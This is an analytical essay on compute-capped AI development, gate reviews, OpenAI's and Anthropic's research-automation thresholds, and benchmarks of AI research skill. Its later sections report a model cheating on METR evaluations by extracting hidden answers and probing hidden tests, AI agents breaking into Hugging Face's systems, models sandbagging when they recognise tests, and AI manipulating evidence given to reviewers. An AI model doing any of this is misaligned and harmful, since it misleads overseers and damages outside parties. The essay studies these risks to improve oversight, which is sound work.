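The formula assumes that s stays constant regardless of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) make the best argument against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improvements in a small modern language model with older methods, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found for 2012 to 2023.

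They found most of the missing gains in methods that work better at larger scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in logarithms, 88% of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady series of inventions may therefore have come from developers using more compute with a couple of old ones.

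Under a cap, those gains would stop growing, and developers would find it harder to discover the next such method. Gundlach and colleagues write that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow progress in algorithms. If so, reviewers would have considerably more time than the first table shows.

But their largest test models had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by frontier standards, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. They also ran no experiments on better data and left out the later stages of training. Ho thinks data may account for most software progress, and he points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives an even lower estimate of 1.6-fold a year, but it holds both the data and the model size fixed.

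Scale-dependent methods would also make each compute step larger than the increase in FLOP suggests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two in a small training run and by a factor of 1,000 in a very large one. When reviewers approve a fourfold increase in FLOP, every such method becomes more valuable at once, and effective compute rises more than fourfold. Software progress would be slower between gates, with a larger jump at each one.

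The next table applies the formula to the main estimates.

| Source of estimate | Yearly software gain (s) | Time to cover a fourfold step at the normal pace | Acceleration factor at which software overtakes a six-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 35 months | 5.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 22 months | 3.7 |
| 2024 study | 3 | 15 months | 2.5 |
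| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 9 months | 1.55 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 7 months | 1.2 |
| MIRI, lower catch-up figure | 16 | 6 months | 1 |

The first two rows leave out most of the gains from data, and the last includes distillation. A cap between 3 and 10 seems most reasonable, but the evidence is poor, and a value outside that range wouldn't be shocking. If that range is right, a six-month review stops working at a speedup somewhere between 1.2x and 2.5x.

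### Shorter reviews and wider margins

The obvious remedy is to review faster. At s = 3, software wouldn't overtake a one-month review until progress was 15 times as fast as normal. Anthropic already asks outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports within 30 days. But they judge the company's written evidence and reasoning, and its policy doesn't require new tests of the model, so the 30 days begin after most of the work is done.

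Anthropic's three-month testing schedule pushed teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that one round was better for finishing three days late, because staff had more time for elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. The company extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A well-funded inspectorate might do better than this one developer with a voluntary policy, but the problem was the time that careful testing takes.

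Reviewers could instead leave a margin by approving only models that are far from dangerous, so that their approval stays valid while software improves. Anthropic's earlier policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer" for this purpose. At s = 3, a sixfold margin lasts about 20 months at the normal pace and four months at an acceleration factor of 5. However, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict how a model would change over that margin. The company thought this posed little risk while capabilities rose smoothly, but a gate is partly meant to protect against capabilities that rise unevenly.

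### What can be hurried

Reviewers can run most automated tests in parallel if they have enough chips. They can also analyze logs faster. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents leave extensive records of their work, including written reasoning, which makes them easier to audit than human researchers. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which employees wouldn't tolerate. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems. Part of a gate review could therefore happen before the model reaches the gate.

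Human baselines are harder to rush. To find out whether a model does research as well as an expert, reviewers have to recruit experts, agree on rules for how they may use AI, and have them attempt the same tasks. Once a baseline exists, testing another model against it takes little effort, so reviewers could prepare baselines in advance. But models outgrow the tasks. Chan and Padarath's group mention that Claude Opus 4.6 had already saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, meaning that it scored too well for them to be informative.

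Harder tasks usually take people longer. In a naive extrapolation by Ho and colleagues, frontier models can complete tasks that take a person 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of about 3 to 30 weeks. If reviewers then wanted a new human baseline for a task at the limit of a model's ability, the human attempt alone would take about two thirds of a six-month review. More staff would let reviewers test more tasks at once but wouldn't shorten any single attempt.

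Rival governments also have to agree on what the test results mean, and running the tests faster doesn't make them trust each other sooner. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors observe that institutions already take years to understand a new technology and respond to it. Faster progress might make politicians pay more attention, but it might also lead them to pass hasty rules that nobody can enforce. Forethought points out that rules could be adequate when governments adopt them but insufficient soon afterwards.

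Some evidence also emerges only with use, since a flaw in AI-written training code may not cause trouble for months. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies go back over AI-generated code and analyses, count the defects, and check whether closer oversight would have caught them. Reviewers would learn a lot from this about whether a developer still controls its own research, but only after the defects have had time to appear.

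A review can only get as short as the parts that can't be sped up. If half of a six-month review can't be sped up and the other half becomes instantaneous, the review still takes three months. Software then overtakes it at an acceleration factor of 5 instead of 2.5 when s = 3, and 3.1 instead of 1.55 when s = 6. If the acceleration is moderate, this improvement might be all the scheme needs.

### AI on the reviewers' side

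Reviewers might keep up with faster development by using AI themselves. If a new model makes developers three times as fast, a similar model could help the people checking their work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think automated tools might eventually oversee research better or more cheaply than people do, and that automating routine work could free researchers to spend more time on oversight. They add that a company might just as easily use that time to make its models more capable.

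The reviewers would have to choose which AI to use. The model under review is the most capable, but it would be helping to decide whether its own developer may train a bigger successor. An older, approved model has less at stake in the decision but may not be capable enough to check the newer one.

In its policy, Anthropic warns that once AI can dramatically speed up AI research, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, and may also be good at deception and at hiding evidence. The company wants such assessments to meet very high standards and to consider carefully whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. It still plans to use AI reviewers on its own logs. But people, or systems they have good reason to trust, have to do the extra checking, and it becomes necessary just as the time for review is shrinking.

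Reviewers could measure how far to trust their tools with a kind of experiment that Chan and Padarath's group describe. Testers instruct an AI to sabotage research, for example by inserting hidden flaws or manipulating test results, and count how often the oversight system catches it. A high detection rate would be only partly reassuring, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and an artificial setting may not resemble the messier work inside a company.

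AI assistance is most useful when people can easily check its output. If an AI reviewer finds a suspicious entry in a million pages of logs, a person can read that entry and decide whether it matters. But if the reviewer reports nothing suspicious, a person can confirm this only by sampling the logs or repeating the search. Approving a compute step depends mostly on reports that nothing suspicious was found, so AI could make rejecting a dangerous model much faster without speeding up the approval of a safe one by much.

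## How AI developers define the threshold and what they promise to do at it

A ceiling on AI research automation depends on what "substantially speed up" means, and some AI companies have tried to define it in safety policies that govern only their own models. These policies set conditional thresholds rather than ceilings, so a company that reaches one may continue once it meets conditions that it mostly sets itself. Still, anyone drafting an international ceiling would probably start from these policies, and small differences in their wording matter a lot.

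Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's policy, which covers more kinds of risk. OpenAI and Anthropic set very different thresholds for research automation, with very different consequences.

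### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI was still applying these levels in September 2026, though it may have changed some of the framework's wording by then.

OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI treats this level mainly as a time to prepare. By then it wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical level.

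The only safeguard OpenAI lists for High self-improvement is stronger security. For High cyber capability, it also requires protection against misuse before external release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. The lack of an internal-use safeguard for self-improvement seems odd, since OpenAI's own staff are likely to be the heaviest users of a model that does AI research. Another part of the framework partly fills this gap by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model can also carry out a long series of seriously harmful actions without human direction.

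OpenAI's Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, identified by either of two indicators. The *leading indicator*, which appears before the capability has had its effect, is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The *lagging indicator*, which appears afterwards, is a model that causes a generational improvement in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, sped up to four weeks, which implies a normal time of about 20 weeks.

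If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume development before implementing them. But OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is still in development, so it would presumably have to implement them first. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out what these safeguards and controls would be. The promise is strict, but it doesn't indicate whether a halt would last weeks or years.

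OpenAI's reason for halting is similar to the argument about gate reviews. It fears that faster research could produce new capabilities and risks too quickly for its current oversight to identify and handle them. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

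### Anthropic's changing definition

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, also had two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of a remote entry-level researcher. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic took this to mean that two years of growth, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, would happen in one year.

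Anthropic estimated that average by multiplying three yearly gains: 4.2-fold from more training compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms, and threefold from improvements made after the main phase of training. The last figure was an informal guess. The product is about 35-fold a year, or roughly 1,200-fold over two years, which the company rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic also had a checkpoint below both levels, defined as the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model fell short of it, the company could rule out both research levels without testing for them directly. The equivalent in a stepwise compute scheme would be a *warning line*, an easier-to-measure level set below the ceiling so that people act before a model reaches the ceiling.

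On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer contained the threshold.

Reaching AI R&D-4 would not have required much more of Anthropic, although the timing looks bad. The level called for a security standard that the company had introduced in May 2025. It also called for a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level, and the company was already publishing reports on the risk of sabotage. The loss of the level mattered mainly because it had served as a warning line.

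Version 3.0 had a single research threshold. A model would reach it if it could, in Anthropic's words, "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic chose the second meaning in version 3.1, from April 2026.

Anthropic also changed the baseline from the rate of progress in 2018 to 2024 to the rate it would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to AI research. The automation of research also had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, and the trend had to be one that could lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

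Version 3.1 added another way to reach the threshold, which doesn't require measuring the pace of progress. Anthropic's models also reach it if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. A generous cost limit is sensible because the price of a new capability usually falls quickly.

One of Anthropic's tests requires AI to replace *all* of the research staff. Models that did 90% of the work could make projects finish up to ten times as fast without meeting that requirement. Anthropic would have to rely on the acceleration test to detect the speedup.

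### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic illustrates the acceleration test with a normal year in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 81-fold growth (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace, even though 18 is twice nine.

The ninefold figure is only an illustration, so comparing the 81-fold result with the 1,000-fold trigger in version 2.1 doesn't show that Anthropic lowered the threshold.

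If compute keeps growing threefold a year, an 81-fold gain in one year also requires a 27-fold gain from algorithms, which normally takes three years. AI would therefore have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress to double the speed of progress overall.

The required increase in research effort may be even larger. Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In the growth model, with λ = 0.7, tripling that rate takes almost five times as much research effort. A fourfold gain in staff productivity, like the one Anthropic's employees reported, could therefore fall short of the threshold.

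### How version 3.4 raised the bar

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires progress to be both twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help and twice as fast as the best sustained progress it has seen without such help, measured over at least three generations of models. It also requires that a continuation of the trend "seems likely to" lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could" do so.

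Both changes make the acceleration test harder to meet, and the replacement test stayed the same. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to a threefold gain per year, but automated AI research keeps it at ninefold, which equals the previous record. The comparison in version 3.1 counts this as acceleration because AI has doubled the pace (a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains). The comparison in version 3.4 doesn't, because progress is no faster than before.

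Anthropic explains in its changelog that it made the change with such cases in mind. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong argument that the overall trend will continue rather than accelerate. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, but admits that a workable definition has been difficult to find.

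That is a reasonable aim for a company policy, but it would be a serious problem for an international ceiling in a stepwise scheme. A compute cap is a "slowdown from other causes", because progress under the cap no longer benefits from the rapid growth in compute that preceded the halt. AI research could therefore accelerate a great deal before the overall pace returned to normal, let alone doubled.

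In Anthropic's example, software normally improves threefold a year. With compute fixed, all progress must come from software, so the version 3.1 comparison requires a ninefold software gain in a year, or twice the normal pace. Version 3.4 requires an 81-fold gain, or four times the normal pace. If 2024 was also a ninefold year, OpenAI's lagging indicator requires five such years of progress in one, so software would have to improve at ten times its normal pace.

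| Definition applied under a fixed compute cap | Software acceleration needed | Time for software to cover a fourfold step at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.1 | 2 times | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 4 times | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI, lagging indicator | 10 times | 1.5 months |

At these growth rates, software progress overtakes a six-month review at an acceleration factor of about 2.5. A ceiling with the version 3.1 wording would take effect before that point, and one with the version 3.4 wording after it. Anthropic can also act on a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed, so the trigger could come earlier. Even so, an agreement would do better to compare software progress with past software progress alone, excluding growth in compute.

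Anthropic has also shifted the burden of proof. Under version 2.1, it had to make the case that a model was well below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met if Anthropic determines that one of the tests has a positive result. A model whose status is unclear would have triggered the old rule but might not trigger the new one.

Anthropic redefined this threshold three times in the first seven months of 2026 and may well do so again. Frequent revision is healthy for a company that is learning to measure something new, but it would be much harder for governments that had to renegotiate a treaty each time.

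### What Anthropic now promises

If a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic promises ambitious work on security, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It also promises to publish *Risk Reports*, which it issues every three to six months regardless. Anthropic uses these reports to describe its models' capabilities and the protections in place, and to explain whether it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the remaining risk. If a report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has removed significant information from the public version, at least one outside reviewer must comment on the report.

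Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If a major reason for going ahead is that other companies are creating similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about its policy, must also approve.

Anthropic has a separate, much more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the research threshold, every frontier developer should be able to make a strong argument that even users with the backing of a major state couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The same should hold for malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. The developer should also be able to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to all of this alone.

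Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

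In the first situation, a competitor could end the delay by catching up, even if the model was no safer than before. That makes the promise weakest in a close race, when developers would be most tempted to skip precautions. Anthropic adds that it could still pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider it.

Anthropic's earlier policy, version 2.1, appeared stricter. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. If a model needed the security standard for AI R&D-4 and Anthropic hadn't met it, the company would pause training of any equally or more capable model. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and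 press the US government to act.

The table compares the old and new levels with OpenAI's.

| Developer and level | Metric | Baseline | Duration | Consequence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Same effect as a mid-career engineer for every researcher | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 | None | Stronger security | Company leadership, with board oversight |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | Superhuman research-scientist agent | Not stated | None | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Company leadership, with board oversight |
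| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | Generational improvement in one fifth of the time | Equivalent progress in 2024 | Several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Company leadership, with board oversight |
| Anthropic 2.1, AI R&D-4 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's work | A remote researcher at Anthropic | None | Stronger security, a written case about misalignment, and a pause in training if security falls short | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
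| Anthropic 2.1, AI R&D-5 | Two years' growth in effective compute within one | Average of 2018 to 2024 | One year, observed or projected | At least security against theft by states, and probably a written case | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic 3.4, replacement | Models can replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Anthropic's own staff | None | Risk Reports and planned safeguards, with delay in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
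| Anthropic 3.4, acceleration | Twice the rate of progress in overall capabilities | Expected rate without AI, and fastest past rate | Not stated | Risk Reports and planned safeguards, with delay in two situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the company that stopped loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

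Anthropic also had trouble telling whether its models had crossed a threshold. In biology, the models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

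Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made its public case weak. Some of the strongest protections may also be beyond any single company. The highest security standard in a study by the research organisation RAND is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. According to the study, meeting that standard is currently impossible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

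*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, says some people will be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". It adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

Williams and Freund were among those who at first reacted badly to the change. They argue that breaking a pledge to pause attracts scrutiny and keeping one sends a credible signal that the danger is real. They don't expect a report that admits high risk while defending deployment to have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering more transparency. They say that if Anthropic really believes the problem is collective action, it should push harder for regulation.

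They nevertheless came to a fairly positive view, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company won't keep. They also argue that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

An international ceiling that applied to every developer would remove the collective-action problem, because nobody would fall behind by stopping. Anthropic itself thinks it would be best for third parties to oversee all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. But such a ceiling would make the incentive problem worse, because a company that admitted its model had reached it would end compute increases for itself and everyone else. Companies therefore can't be left to judge whether their own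 models have reached the ceiling.

### Objections to OpenAI's red line

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late. The essay estimates that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the lagging indicator is met. If "several months" means six, a constant five times the normal pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress in that time, and a gradual rise to that pace beforehand would add more.

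OpenAI's threshold requires only one of the two indicators. The leading one might come first, but it would give little early warning, because the model would already be superhuman at AI research. AI could speed up research considerably while still worse than the best human scientists, because it is fast and cheap. The High level would probably cover that stage, but OpenAI doesn't promise to stop there.

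The essay also objects that the definition is too vague to measure. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, specify how many months "several" is, or name a test for a superhuman research scientist. Yet OpenAI lists measurability among its five criteria for tracking a risk at this level. However, its 2024 baseline is fixed, and outsiders can examine it. Anthropic's comparison with a world in which AI didn't help is more relevant, but nobody can observe that world.

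Another objection concerns who decides whether the threshold has been reached. According to the essay, self-improvement is the only category in the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's published safety document for that model, with no external evaluators. The leadership that would lose money from a halt therefore interprets an unclear definition using its own tests. This may be the most serious objection, because better wording alone wouldn't fix it.

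The proposed replacement is to halt when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has reached two months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. Two months is roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer couldn't reinterpret it as easily as "generational improvement".

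The essay contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. OpenAI promises to halt at its threshold, while Anthropic will often be free to continue past its own, so Anthropic's earlier threshold does not by itself make it more cautious. An international ceiling would need both Anthropic's earlier threshold and OpenAI's promise to halt, a combination neither company has adopted.

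### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's framework requires the company to stop further development at the Critical threshold for either self-improvement or cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The best available evidence of how this halt would work is OpenAI's response to a cybersecurity risk in 2026.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated August 7, 2026, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, and it acted on the suspicion without waiting for proof.

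OpenAI's response was narrower than most people would expect from the words "halt further development". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pause internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. Work that met the requirements could apparently continue.

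OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, explains the company's approach. Astra was one reason for it. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its internal research and a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It wanted stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. It had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28.

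On September 1, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Given suitable tools, the model could find new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each stage. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI planned to release.

OpenAI relied on fairly familiar protections. It further isolated its testing environments to keep AI systems from escaping and attacking other companies. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safeguards could also pause or stop a user's task if they detected possible misuse, and that OpenAI warned they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. When an action was flagged, ChatGPT and Codex users might have to review it, while tasks run through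 the API would stop.

The episode is more encouraging than a sceptic might have predicted, because OpenAI applied its policy to a valuable product, announced an uncertain result within a day, and delayed work it wanted to do. But the company decided for itself what counted as a halt, which safeguards were sufficient and when to resume, all within a few weeks. The Hugging Face attack had also given it an unusually concrete reason to be careful, whereas a gradual increase in the speed of research might not produce any incident.

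Cybersecurity is also the easier case, because most of OpenAI's release safeguards control what customers can do with the model. With AI research, the most important user is the developer. OpenAI could withhold a model that reached the Critical threshold for AI research from every customer and still use it to build the next one.

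## Testing whether a model can do AI research

If a ceiling applied to every developer, gate reviewers would need their own way to tell whether a model had reached it. They could give the model research tasks and compare its results with those of human experts. These tests work well for weak models but have become less informative as models have improved.

### What a gate test must show

Suppose a developer in the example scheme has trained a model at 1.6×10^26 FLOP and wants to move up to 6.4×10^26. Reviewers connect the model to a *scaffold*, software that lets it run programs, use tools and keep notes. The combination is an *agent*, which can work for long periods without supervision. The reviewers then give the agent AI research tasks, let it work for hours or days, and compare its results with a human baseline. They must use the results to argue either that the model is safely below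 the ceiling or that the model has reached it.

Reviewers can show that a model is below the ceiling by using tasks that are easier than speeding up AI research but necessary for it. For example, a model that can't get a small training run to work won't transform the field. Failing such a task is enough to show that the model is below the ceiling, provided the reviewers got it to perform at its best. Showing that a model has reached the ceiling takes a much harder test, because a model could pass every task and still be of little use to a lab if the tasks leave out something that real research requires.

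In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR argued that the model was safely below the threshold. METR saw no important changes in the model's architecture or training incentives, and estimated that it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 2 hours 42 minutes. The uncertainty ranged from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but even the upper end was low enough that it hardly affected the conclusion. Anthropic's old checkpoint of two- to eight-hour software tasks relied on the same reasoning.

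The best models of 2026 pass the easy tests, so reviewers can no longer use failure on those tests as evidence that a model can't do AI research. Nobody has a convincing test for showing that a model can do it.

### The first research-engineering tests

Most tests of AI research skill give an agent a fixed metric to improve and use a program to check the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) surveys more than twenty such tests and experiments. RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits.

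*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Agents had 24 hours and one graphics chip for each competition. An entry earned a medal if it would have ranked high enough on the human leaderboard, which in the largest competitions means the top 10%. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's o1-preview, earned medals in 16.9% of the competitions.

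GPT-4o earned medals in 0.8%, 4.4% or 8.7% of competitions, depending on which of three scaffolds it used. With eight tries at each competition, o1-preview doubled its score to 34.1%. A reviewer who tested GPT-4o only with the worst scaffold would have underestimated it tenfold, a serious mistake when the purpose is to show that a model is safe to build on.

By August 2026, *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) had reported that Claude Opus 4.8 won medals in 73.3% of the competitions with Anthropic's standard coding tool, and that the team's own system won them in 80.0%. Running the models cost roughly $3,000 with the team's system and $38,000 with the standard tool. The team ran both tests itself to promote its own product, and newer models may have seen public Kaggle solutions during training. Still, even the lower score is more than four times the best result from 2024.

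Replicating published research is a harder test. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference and had them rebuild the experiments without the original code. The work was divided into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements with help from the papers' authors. The best agent averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%.

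An agent would have needed only about 41% to match an expert on those three papers. Without the human result, a reader might assume it needed close to 100%. Tests like this are also slow to build and mark. Each paper's marking scheme took several weeks to write, and expert marking took tens of hours per attempt, so PaperBench uses an AI judge that agreed reasonably well with human markers.

Models have since become much better at an easier kind of replication, rerunning a study with its original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that their scores on CORE-Bench, which tests this, rose from about 20% in 2024 to near-perfect fifteen months later. But a model replicating a paper is given the idea, and one in a Kaggle competition is given something to predict, so neither task tests whether it can choose what to research.

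### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon measures very different models on one scale. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and records how consistently the model completes each one. It then calculates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half the three-hour tasks and few of the twelve-hour tasks, its time horizon is about three hours.

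eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the hours in METR's long-task score are the time a person would need, and that the model may finish much sooner.

Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can handle has recently doubled roughly every four months. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could handle four-minute tasks. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle 12-hour tasks.

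METR's tasks haven't grown at the same rate. Once a model completes most of the longest ones, METR has no harder tasks for finding the length at which the model's success rate falls to half. METR estimated a horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The measurement broke down more visibly in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would decide its score. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

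| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, which means METR didn't know the true figure. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Discarding the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The usual method is sensible for ranking models, but it is the least cautious of the three for showing that a model is below a ceiling.

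METR considers none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but METR's own test contributed little to it. OpenAI, which supplied part of the evidence, also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

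Cheating raises a model's score, but a model might also recognise a test and deliberately do worse than it could. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, among the reasons to interpret its own alignment tests cautiously.

METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for a newer model since then. This complicates the proposal to halt AI development at a two-month horizon, because two months is at least 320 working hours, or 20 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they would take about 17 months to go from 16 hours to 320. METR would need much longer tasks well over a year before the halt was due, and people willing to spend two months on each one.

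### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic repeats one research test with every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

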